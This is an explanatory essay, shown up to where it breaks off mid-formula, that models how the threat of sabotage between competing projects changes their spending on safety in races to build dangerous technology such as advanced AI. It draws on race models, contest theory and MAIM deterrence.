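# How the Threat of Sabotage Changes Safety Investment in Races for Dangerous Technology

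## Why races erode safety, and what counts as sabotage

A technology race is a competition to be the first to build a technology, with a large prize for the winner. The competing projects may be firms, laboratories or state programmes. In some races the technology can also cause a disaster, meaning a catastrophe that harms every competitor, not only the one that built it. Most recent authors have advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but the reasoning applies to any dangerous technology that brings a prize to whoever builds it first. A project can make disaster less likely through safety investment, which is the money, time or computing power it spends on precautions, but this slows the project down.

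Since at least 2013, researchers have studied how racing weakens the motive to spend on safety, but their models mostly leave out rivals' ability to attack each other. Suppose two states are each a year or two away from an AI system that neither is sure it can control. If either system goes wrong, both suffer. Each state can also use drones, hackers or agents to set the other back by several months, and each knows the other can do the same. The question is whether the threat of sabotage makes the two projects more careful or less.

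Attacks of this kind already happen. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones took out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A strike on Russia's largest data center was part of a series that appeared to target Moscow's AI ambitions, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also describes attacks in the Gulf. The strikes between Russia and Ukraine are good evidence of what rivals can reach, but weak evidence of how a leading project would behave under threat, because the two countries are at war and neither leads in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang,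 2025) had already argued that states could deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### Speed, safety and who bears the harm

Safety and speed compete for the same inputs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI laboratories that split their computing power between serving customers, research on stronger systems and research on safety. Safety knowledge also builds up over time, so a laboratory that hurries reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to control it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats racing as a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. In Gan's model, slowing down can also add risk, because the laboratory spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. Delay lowers the risk only if the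 extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

A project weighing speed against safety leaves out much of the harm. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, but a disaster would also destroy what its rivals have at stake and hurt people who were never in the race. Gan's worked example illustrates how much this can distort the choice. Three laboratories are in the last stretch of development, between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Gan measures danger by the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per month given that none has happened yet, and sums it over the months to get cumulative hazard. Under a common rule that set one pace for all three laboratories to maximize their joint profit, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A laboratory racing for itself would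 need a cut of 0.083, about 33 times as much.

Part of that difference arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The larger part comes from the prize, because a head start raises one laboratory's chance of winning by lowering the other two's. Gan chose the strength of this second effect to make racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, so its size is closer to an assumption than a finding. Neither effect alone produces so fast a race. If speed brought no advantage in winning the prize, the research share would fall from 50 percent to 0.33 percent. If each laboratory counted the full hazard of its own research but still competed for the prize, the share would fall to 3.1 percent.

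### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a single round of choices. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Only the winner's safety matters after that. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

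A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad it is to lose to a rival that builds safely. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards another's victory as 40 percent as bad as disaster.

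Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. All the teams might prefer that everyone be more careful, yet each would lose if it alone became more careful. Teams could reach this position gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to a rival's last cut, until no team gains from cutting further.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the calculation is short. Let the leader's capability exceed the laggard's by Δ = 0.3, with enmity at 0.5, and let the leader choose safety 0.6. The laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety below 0.3, because it has to make up the 0.3 that it lacks in capability. Winning that way is worth just under 0.3 to it. Losing is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. Had the leader chosen 0.8 instead,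 the laggard could have won with safety just under 0.5 and would have preferred that to the 0.4 it gets from losing. And a leader that went below 0.6 would only be adding risk to a race it wins anyway. In general the laggard stops being tempted where *s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives the winner's safety:

*s* = Δ / *e*, with a ceiling of 1.

In the example, the chance of disaster is 40 percent, even though the better team wins and both teams know in advance that it will. This risk arises because the laggard might be reckless, although it loses and its recklessness never takes effect.

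If enmity rises to 1, the same lead supports a safety of only 0.3. If it falls to 0.3 or less, the leader can choose total safety. A smaller lead also reduces safety. With Δ = 0.1 and *e* = 0.5, the winner's safety falls to 0.2. Anything that changes the lead, including an attack, therefore changes how safe the winner is. Enmity can also change. Bova and colleagues show that, in this model, a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes acts exactly like a reduction in enmity, because it then matters less who wins. An attack would plausibly increase enmity, though their model does not include one.

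Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's odds of winning by a predictable amount, and with *n* teams the equilibrium safety is μ/(*en*), again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams, with μ and *e* both at 0.5, each team chooses a safety of 0.5. If capabilities are public, the winner's safety averages only a third, because the two teams are often nearly level. With five teams the figures drop to 0.2 and about 0.17. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge is dangerous, but this follows from the formula, because a leader who can see a close rival has a reason to cut safety. A larger μ makes every version of the game safer, because cutting safety then matters less relative to capability.

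### What later models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how the number of competing firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms still race. Dziuda explains, in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*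 (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using investment theory, and calls the conditions under which firms continue despite expected losses the "suicide region".

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that in markets with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because firms can spend more on it alongside speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not study sabotage, but sabotage destroys resources, so their result is at least a reason not to assume that a damaged project must be safer because it is slower.

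Gan uses an example to show how faster racing can offset part of an improvement in safety. The example starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept their old pace, the chance would fall to 63 percent. Instead they speed up, raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. These percentages are specific to the example, but the same reasoning applies to sabotage, whose effect on the final risk also includes the projects' response.

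*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) casts some doubt on this picture with a model in which two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. The hazard of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds that threshold. When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, and when the hazard is high, only restraint is, even with no government to enforce it. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. Information about rivals therefore helps in this model, although it hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*. The two results are compatible because a team that chooses its safety level only once can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, while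 a firm that can adjust its pace can also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back itself. How badly a race erodes safety thus depends on how dangerous the projects think the technology is, and on whether they can see and respond to each other's moves in time.

### Sabotage in the theory of contests

Economists use the word contest for any situation in which competitors spend resources on a prize and cannot recover them if they lose. Promotions, elections, patent races and wars all qualify. Dye (1984), in *The Trouble with Tournaments*, and Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, were the first to include destructive behaviour in this theory. Lazear studied workers whose pay depends on how they compare with colleagues, and defined sabotage as a costly action by which one worker reduces another's output. More generally, sabotage is a deliberate, costly act that damages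 a rival's chance of winning. The costs include carrying out the act, hiding it and being penalised if someone finds out.

A contestant in such a model decides how much effort to put into its own performance and how much into harming each rival. The chances of winning add up to one, so any chance a rival loses goes to other contestants, and sabotage is worth doing as long as the added chance of the prize is worth more than the added cost. Sabotage can also leave property intact. In the 1890s John Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen to follow his competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed.

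The gap between winning and losing makes sabotage attractive. Lazear found that when rewards depend on relative performance, narrowing pay differences reduces uncooperative behaviour. In a race for a dangerous technology, enmity measures a similar gap, so the rivals with the strongest motive to skimp on safety will also tend to have the strongest motive to attack.

Both sides in a race may end up sabotaging each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The last version of the game adds catastrophic risks that accumulate, and conditions for cooperation can then appear, much as restraint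 appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model once the hazard is high enough.

Theft and cheating are distinct from sabotage, though an act can involve more than one of them. Theft raises the thief's own performance. A project that copies a rival's designs moves faster but does not slow the rival. If it also wipes the originals, that part is sabotage. Cheating in the narrow sense distorts the cheater's own result, as when an athlete dopes or a project fakes its safety tests to launch early. Some acts are both cheating and sabotage, such as a boxer putting an irritant on his gloves.

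Punishment is harder to distinguish from sabotage. A punisher responds to a broken norm, often without expecting material gain, whereas a saboteur wants to win. But a powerful competitor can write the norm to suit itself. The strikes on Yandex were retaliation, but they also appear to have been aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. Similarly, an attacker under MAIM could call its strike a response to a forbidden bid for dominance, and the strike would still set a competitor back. For a project deciding how much to spend on safety, the attacker's motive probably matters less than what conduct would provoke an attack and how many months of delay it would cause.

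### Rush, harden or slow down

Most of the race models above include a shared disaster but leave out sabotage, which contest theory studies only in settings without such a disaster. The last version of Root's game includes both, but its main results concern whether the two states cooperate or sabotage each other. That leaves open what a threatened project does about safety. It might rush. If sabotage is likely to come before the project finishes, each month saved means one less month of exposure, and testing is easy to cut.

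A project may instead harden itself against sabotage by spending on guards, secure networks, dispersal or underground sites. Governments and companies can reduce the risk to data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. But this protection takes money and skilled labour, which a project may draw from its safety work as easily as from its work on speed.

The third possibility is that projects slow down, either because the expectation of sabotage makes effort less worthwhile or because rivals attack only projects that move too fast. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the hopeful version of MAIM, in which the United States and China raise their capabilities slowly and safely together while the threat of sabotage remains. A threat to every project might reduce risk more than restraint by one project would. In Gan's example, when one of the three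 laboratories slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls only 27 percent as much as it would under the rule. But slower projects are safer only if they use the time for safety. A project can also combine responses, for example by hardening its computers against attack by moving them underground, then rushing its testing to make up the delay.

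## A two-project model of safety under sabotage

Whether a threatened project rushes, strengthens its defenses or slows down depends partly on how an attack would affect its speed. A small model of two equal projects isolates that effect. The model is an illustration, so its percentages show whether safety rises or falls but don't measure the size of any real risk.

### The race without sabotage

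Each project has a budget of 1, which could stand for money, computing power or researchers' time. It spends *x* on speed and the rest, *s* = 1 − *x*, on safety. Both projects choose once, at the same moment, and project *i* beats project *j* with probability

*x*ᵢ / (*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ).

A project's chance of finishing first is its share of the two projects' combined spending on speed, so a project that spends twice as much on speed as its rival wins two times out of three. This rule fits a race in which the decisive breakthrough could come on any day and each project's hazard rate (here for finishing, not for disaster) is proportional to its spending on speed.

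The danger and the payoffs are those of Armstrong and colleagues, with a disaster probability of 1 − *s* for the winner and payoffs of 1 for a safe win, 1 − *e* for a safe loss and 0 for a disaster. If *P* is project *i*'s chance of winning, its expected payoff is

*P* *s*ᵢ + (1 − *P*)(1 − *e*) *s*ⱼ.

Now let the project move a little of its budget from safety to speed. Its chance of winning goes up. When both projects are equally safe, winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, and when both spend *x* on speed, extra spending raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4*x*). The cost is a more dangerous technology, which matters to the project only if it wins, and that happens half the time. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

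*es* / (4*x*) = 1/2.

Putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives

*s* = 2 / (2 + *e*).

When *e* = 1, each project chooses a safety level of 0.667 and the chance of disaster is 33 percent. When *e* = 0.5, each chooses 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

At *e* = 1, when both projects spend 0.333 on speed, neither gains by changing its spending alone. Each wins half the time with safety 0.667, for a payoff of 0.333. If one project raised its speed spending to 0.4, it would win 55 percent of the time, but its safety would fall to 0.6 and its payoff to 0.327. If it cut its speed spending to 0.25, its payoff would be 0.321. Both would gain by slowing down together. If each spent only 0.1 on speed, each would still win half the time, and its payoff would be 0.45.

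At *e* = 0, the formula gives total safety and no spending on speed, because the model doesn't penalize finishing late. The model doesn't represent time, so it also leaves out exposure to attack over time.

### What damage to speed does

Sabotage reduces the speed a project gets from its spending. Let *y* be a project's effective speed, meaning its speed after sabotage. Project *i* now wins with probability *y*ᵢ / (*y*ᵢ + *y*ⱼ). We assume that both projects expect the same damage and suffer it, which excludes random knockouts and uneven races.

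The choice of safety depends on how much effective speed another unit of spending still buys. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the percentage rise in *y* from 1 percent more spending on speed, which economists call an elasticity. Extra spending now raises the chance of winning at a rate of η/(4*x*), and the same steps as before give

*s* = 2 / (2 + *e*η).

The formula does not include the size of the damage, so a mild attack can reduce safety while a devastating one leaves it unchanged, depending on how each affects η. Because η multiplies enmity, an attack that raises η by a third has the same effect on safety as raising enmity by a third.

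Suppose first that each project loses a quarter of its speed, whatever it spends. Tampered chips that run slow wherever a project installs them would do this. In this case *y* = 0.75*x*, and 1 percent more spending still brings 1 percent more effective speed, so η = 1. The 0.75 cancels out of the odds of winning, and at *e* = 1 safety stays at 0.667.

Now suppose that each project loses a fixed 0.1 of speed. An attack that destroys one data center of a given size comes close to this, if the loss doesn't depend on how much else the project has built. Effective speed is *x* − 0.1, so η = *x* / (*x* − 0.1), which is more than 1. In equilibrium at *e* = 1, each project spends 0.4 on speed and keeps 0.3 of it, so η is 1.33. Safety falls to 0.60, and the chance of disaster rises from 33 to 40 percent.

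| Attack on both projects | Enmity *e* | η | Safety | Effective speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 33% |
| Each loses a quarter of its speed | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Each loses a fixed 0.1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 40% |
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Each loses a quarter of its speed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Each loses a fixed 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 28% |

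At *e* = 1 both attacks take a quarter of each project's speed, since the fixed loss is 0.1 out of 0.4. But only the fixed loss increases the reward for spending more on speed. It leaves both projects with little speed, so each added unit changes the odds more. If both spend 0.333 on speed and nobody attacks, another 0.01 raises a project's chance of winning by about 0.74 percentage points. If both have just lost 0.1, the same 0.01 raises it by about 1.05 points. Each project gives up the same amount of safety for that 0.01 in both cases, so the projects move money from safety to speed until the gain in the chance of winning no longer outweighs the loss of safety. A proportional loss also leaves both projects slow, but it takes a quarter of each added unit as well, and the two effects cancel.

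For a fixed loss of size *k*, safety is 2(1 − *k*) / (2 + *e*), the same as if each project had started with a budget of 1 − *k* and nobody had attacked. At *e* = 1, two-thirds of the loss comes out of safety and one-third out of effective speed. A project rebuilding after such an attack would draw on its safety budget to repair its lost speed, even though it would appear to be repairing only speed.

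The chance of disaster rises more in the friendlier race, by 8 points instead of 6.7. With *e* = 0.5, the projects spend little on speed to begin with, so a loss of 0.1 takes a larger share of it. Low enmity still makes the race safer overall, but it does not protect against this effect. Damage that grew faster than speed would have the opposite effect, pushing η below 1 and raising safety.

### If projects can buy replacements

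These results depend largely on the fixed budget. In a closely related model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), players instead buy as much computing power as they want at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance, the same rule as above. Performance grows with the computing power spent on it raised to a power β, and safety grows with the computing power spent on it raised to a power α. Each extra 1 percent of performance also reduces safety by about θ percent. The model is too complicated to solve on paper, so Jensen and colleagues used a computer to adjust each player's choice to the other's until neither changed.

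Their players cannot attack each other, but suppose an attack destroyed a fixed amount of the computing power that each player had bought for performance. Each player would buy that amount again. Its performance, its safety and the chance of disaster would be the same as without the attack, but it would have spent more. Their model does not let players drop out, as some might if the cost grew large enough. So the rise from 33 to 40 percent disappears if projects can replace their losses at an unchanged price. It occurs only if there is a shortage of something that safety work also uses.

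Such shortages are plausible in the short run, more so for some inputs than for others. Jensen and colleagues chose to model computing power partly because firms can add physical capital more easily than workers. By that reasoning, losing experienced researchers would harm safety more than losing machines, though losing machines would also matter where chips and electricity are scarce. A firm with customers could also divert computing power from serving them. In Gan's model, laboratories always keep 5 percent of their computing power for safety and take any extra capability research from the share that serves customers, which is 45 percent at full speed. Such a laboratory could regain its speed without cutting the computing power it uses for safety, but it would lose revenue.

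In this setting, attacks that reduce both players' performance by the same fraction are no longer always neutral. They change nothing else when θ is zero, but when θ is positive they make the players safer, because a weaker system is easier to keep safe. This safety gain requires the attacks to leave the finished system less capable, and it disappears if they only delay the system.

Attacks may also destroy computing power regardless of whether it is used for safety or performance. A player that loses a fifth of everything it buys pays a quarter more for each unit it can use, so the attack works like a price rise. For identical players, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When computing power becomes more expensive, players use less of it for both safety and performance. Less safety work makes disaster more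 likely, but lower performance makes it less likely, and the second effect outweighs the first when θ is large enough. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1.

The two-project model has no equivalent of θ, so losing a tenth of the whole budget always reduces safety, for example from 0.667 to 0.60 at *e* = 1. Which model is more accurate depends on how quickly safety gets harder as systems improve. Jensen and colleagues tested their condition at many combinations of values but did not prove it, and they acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does.

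### If the most reckless project sets the risk

In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. In the base case of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, every player can cause one independently. Making that change in the two-project model at *e* = 1 does not change either project's choices, because the rival's safety multiplies a project's payoff by a number that the project cannot influence. But either project can now cause a disaster, so the total risk is 56 percent without sabotage and 64 percent when both lose a fixed 0.1.

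In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) goes further by assuming that the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond a critical level that no one knows, it brings catastrophe to all the players. Polborn's historical example is the wartime race for an atomic bomb, when leading physicists on both the American and German sides worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere.

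In Polborn's model, a player who is more careful than a rival lowers its own odds of winning without reducing the risk, which the rival still sets. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, even if some value winning far more than others, and the player that values winning most determines how strict those restrictions can be. Suppose an attack makes one project more bitter about losing. In the two-project model, this first affects that project's own safety. In Polborn's model, it raises both projects' risk if that project was already keener to win than its rival. Otherwise, it changes nothing until that project becomes the keener of the two.

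The η formula applies almost unchanged to Polborn's model, which raises each player's strength to a power α before comparing shares. This α, unrelated to the one above, measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If sabotage reduces a technology's strength without making it less dangerous, η multiplies α in the equilibrium condition. Equal proportional damage is again neutral, and a fixed loss acts like an increase in decisiveness.

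One of Polborn's examples has two players, a prize worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, an α of 3, and a risk that rises linearly as restrictions loosen. The equilibrium chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent. A fixed loss of a quarter of each player's strength would raise it to 8.7 percent. If α is 1 and players see losing as no better than catastrophe, the example gives the same chances of catastrophe as the two-project model, 33 and 40 percent.

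Here, however, these figures describe only the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because restraint cannot lower the risk if a rival has dropped all restrictions. A fixed loss thus rules out some of the safer outcomes, but it raises the actual risk only if the players would otherwise have reached one of them. Polborn gives some reason to think they might, since the safest equilibrium is the natural one to coordinate on and the only one left if the players move in turn.

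In Polborn's example, adding competitors reduces risk, from 6.7 percent with two players to about 6.1 percent with three and 2.6 percent with ten, because a little extra strength is less likely to beat all the others. In the two-project model, adding a third equal project instead lowers safety at *e* = 1 from 0.667 to 0.60, because a project suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and it wins less often with more rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Polborn among them, also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. Conclusions about the number of projects should therefore not rest on the two-project model alone.

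### How luck decides the winner

The rule for picking the winner matters more than any assumption discussed so far. In the two-project model the odds depend on the ratio of the two speeds, while other race models use a difference. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has the same payoffs, but the frontrunner's odds depend on its lead relative to the uncertainty in the technology, and a country that gives up some safety adds a fixed amount to its lead. In Gan's model the odds depend on the difference between the laboratories' arrival dates, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 1.08. Armstrong and colleagues compare scores, and only the gap between the scores matters.

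If two projects compete on the difference between their speeds, an equal fixed loss cancels out, so neither the reward for extra speed nor safety changes. A three-month lead is still three months after sabotage delays both projects by a year. Proportional damage now makes the race safer, because each unit of spending adds less to a project's lead. Suppose the contest follows the logistic curve used in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with the amount of luck set so that safety without sabotage is again 0.667 at *e* = 1. If both projects lose a quarter of their speed, safety rises to 0.89 and the chance of disaster falls from 33 to 11 percent.

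Neither of the original results holds as stated, but the ranking between them does. Under either rule, fixed damage leaves the projects less safe than proportional damage, because a proportional attack removes part of every extra unit of speed, while a fixed attack removes none of it.

Which rule fits better depends on where the uncertainty lies. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) reviews models of both kinds. In one, luck is added to each contestant's output, and the chance of winning depends on the difference in output. In the other, luck multiplies output, which leads to the ratio rule under a particular assumption about how luck is distributed. A race that depends on an unpredictable discovery is closer to the ratio rule. If the remaining work is mostly known and the main uncertainty is who will finish first, the difference rule probably fits better, and an equal fixed delay does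 less harm. Recent AI development has had some of both, so a fixed loss could cause the rise to 40 percent but would not necessarily do so.

### If sabotage is itself a choice

The two-project model takes the damage from sabotage as given, whereas contest theory treats sabotage as something competitors choose and pay for. Amegashie lists several ways to model the effects of sabotage, which correspond to different values of η. An attack that subtracts from a rival's output resembles the fixed loss. One that raises a rival's cost of effort resembles proportional damage, because doubling the price of speed halves the speed a given budget buys.

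Amegashie's survey also covers sabotage that makes the prize less valuable to a rival. In the two-project model, this is the least harmful kind. If the threat of attack cut the value of a safe win from 1 to 0.9, safety would rise slightly at *e* = 0.5, from 0.80 to 0.82, because there would be less to race for, and would not change at *e* = 1. A threat to spoil the winner's technology after the race might therefore be better for safety than a threat to slow both projects during it, though the model leaves out what a project might do to finish before anyone could act.

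*Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies the proportional case and proves that a two-player contest of this kind has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. It also shows that the contest can be rewritten as an ordinary one without sabotage, in which a player's chance of winning depends on its share of total effort, but with a more complicated cost of effort. The players have no shared disaster to fear, so the proof does not cover safety, but it suggests looking for the effect of proportional sabotage in the cost of the attacks.

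Attack spending reduces safety when both come out of the same budget. Suppose each project puts a tenth of its budget into sabotage and the resulting damage is proportional. The damage cancels out of the odds, but each project has only 0.9 of its budget left to divide between speed and safety, in the same proportions as before. At *e* = 1, spending on speed falls from 0.333 to 0.30 and spending on safety from 0.667 to 0.60. The chance of disaster reaches 40 percent again, this time because of what the projects spend on attacks rather than the damage they suffer. Similarly, in Amegashie's worked example, total effort is the same whether or not sabotage is possible, so every unit spent on destruction replaces a unit of productive work. Projects that also fund safety can take part of that unit from their safety spending.

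*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of theory and experiments, concludes that the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. This seems to conflict with the fixed-loss case, in which projects spend more on speed. One reason for the difference is that in most contest models a discouraged competitor can keep whatever it does not spend, whereas both projects here must use their whole budget, so spending less on speed would mean spending more on safety. Another is that strong performers in those contests often attract more attacks, while a fixed loss is the same for fast and slow projects.

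The share of a budget spent on attacks also depends on how evenly matched the competitors are. Liu and colleagues find that sabotage can be more intense when two players differ little in productivity, and that the more productive player is not necessarily sabotaged more. Equal projects, which this model assumes throughout, may therefore have the most reason to divert money from safety to attacks.

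## When the threat makes projects rush

Safety work takes time, and a project that has not finished can still lose. The two-project model does not represent time, so it cannot show how much testing a threatened project would give up to finish sooner.

### How long to keep testing

A project that could launch its technology at any time must decide how long to work on safety first. After *t* years of this work, the chance that the technology causes a disaster is exp(−*kt*), where *k* measures how fast the work reduces the risk. With *k* = 1 per year, the chance is 37 percent after one year and 14 percent after two. Meanwhile, a rival may finish first or sabotage may put the project out of the race. The total hazard rate of these two events is δ, so the chance of still being in the race after *t* years is exp(−δ*t*).

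Let a safe launch be worth *V* and every other outcome nothing, so that losing is as bad as disaster. The project's expected payoff is

*V* exp(−δ*t*) (1 − exp(−*kt*)).

Write *r* for the risk that remains at launch. Working slightly longer lowers *r* at a rate of *kr* a year. It also exposes the project, at a rate of δ a year, to losing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *r*. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal, *kr* = δ(1 − *r*), which gives

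*r* = δ / (*k* + δ).

Suppose the rival's hazard is 0.25 a year, so that it would take four years on average to finish. With *k* = 1, the project launches after about 19 months of safety work, at a risk of 20 percent. One more month would lower the risk by about 1.7 percentage points. But the rival has a 2.1 percent chance of finishing in that month, and since the launch would have been safe four times out of five, the expected loss from waiting is also about 1.7 points. If there is also a sabotage hazard of 0.25 a year, the project launches after about 13 months, at a risk of 33 percent. The project does six months less safety work because of the threat, even if no one ever attacks.

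| Case | Rival's hazard | Sabotage hazard | Months of safety work | Risk at launch | Chance that this project causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 0.25 | 0 | 19.3 | 20% | 13% |
| Sabotage on top of the rival's hazard | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13.2 | 33% | 19% |
| Sabotage that also slows the rival | 0.05 | 0.15 | 21.5 | 16.7% | 12% |

The last column is lower than the risk at launch because the project does not always launch. Sabotage cuts its chance of launching from 67 to 58 percent. This partly offsets the added risk from rushing, although whoever finishes instead may also cause a disaster.

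These figures assume that a successful attack ends the project. An attack that only halves the project's prospects counts half as much, so the same sabotage hazard would bring the risk at launch to 27 percent instead of 33. The formula depends only on the ratio of δ to *k*, so halving *k* has the same effect as doubling δ. If saboteurs halved *k* by destroying the computers that a project used for testing, the risk would rise from 20 to 33 percent, even if the project faced no further threat. A project could lower the sabotage hazard by paying for protection.

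Any steady loss from delay has the same effect as δ, even without a rival or saboteur. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs progress in safety against what people alive today lose by waiting, and its models suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings, its best plan is to reach the needed capability quickly and then pause briefly. Under a threat of sabotage, that would be a bad time to pause, because the project would have a nearly finished system that its enemies still had time to destroy.

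### When sabotage slows the rival

A threat of sabotage can lower the total hazard, because it may also hold back the rival. If attacks cut the rival's hazard from 0.25 to 0.05 but expose the project to a sabotage hazard of 0.15, the total falls to 0.20. The project then works on safety for over 21 months and launches at a risk of 16.7 percent, lower than it would be without sabotage. In general, a project under threat launches more safely if attacks reduce its rival's hazard by more than the sabotage hazard they add.

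This can easily be true of one project and false of the other. In the example, the rival is now one-fifth as likely to finish in any given month, so it is probably under much heavier attack than the project it is racing. By the same formula, the rival may have good reason to rush.

The calculation also holds the rival's hazard fixed at 0.05, but a rival that rushed would raise it again. Once it returns to 0.10, the project's gain in safety disappears. The 33 percent in the earlier case is too low for the same reason. If both projects face a sabotage hazard of 0.25, and halving the time spent on safety doubles a project's chance of finishing in any month, each shortens its testing partly because the other has done so. They settle at about 11 months of safety work and a risk of 41 percent. The exact figure depends on the assumption about speed, but the rush will be worse under any assumption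 in which haste brings a rival's finish closer.

### Whether the threat outlasts completion

So far a disaster has been no worse than losing. If it instead costs the project *D*, while losing still costs nothing, the best remaining risk becomes

*r* = δ*V* / ((*V* + *D*)(*k* + δ)).

When *D* equals *V*, the risks halve, to 10 percent without sabotage and 16.7 percent with it. The threat still raises the risk by two-thirds, but the size of the prize now matters, which sabotage can also affect.

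If enemies can still attack the technology after launch, winning is worth less, and the project has less reason to hurry. If this continuing threat halves the prize, *V*, the risk comes to 11 percent, and most of the rush is gone. To remove all of it, the threat would have to destroy 57 percent of the prize. When *D* is much larger than *V*, halving the prize nearly halves the risk, and the project is more careful than it would be without sabotage. When *D* is zero, the prize cancels out of the formula, so a lasting threat does not reduce the rush.

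The argument that threats make projects rush is therefore strongest when finishing protects a project from attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues against MAIM that threatened attacks probably won't deter progress, because a side that reaches superintelligence before the strike arrives will be able to block the strike. It adds that neither side could easily tell when the other had reached the critical moment, and predicts "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Root's games of US–Chinese competition support this argument, since allowing preemptive strikes worsens both the competitive incentives and the instability.

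Immunity might not come so quickly. A superintelligent system would still need electricity and data centers for some time after its launch, and it would have to protect them before it had built anything new. If securing them took months, a rival could still strike in the meantime, and the prize would be worth less to a project that had rushed to reach it.

### When waiting offers no protection

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models the rival as an opponent that can deploy AGI at any moment, rather than as the steady hazard of the exposure model. It examines when each of two states would rather deploy than let the other deploy first. Each state decides only when to deploy. As in the exposure model, safety grows with time, with a chance of success π that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

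The player that deploys first pays an investment cost *I*. If the system is safe, that player takes the whole prize *V*. If it isn't, both players suffer a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are

deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

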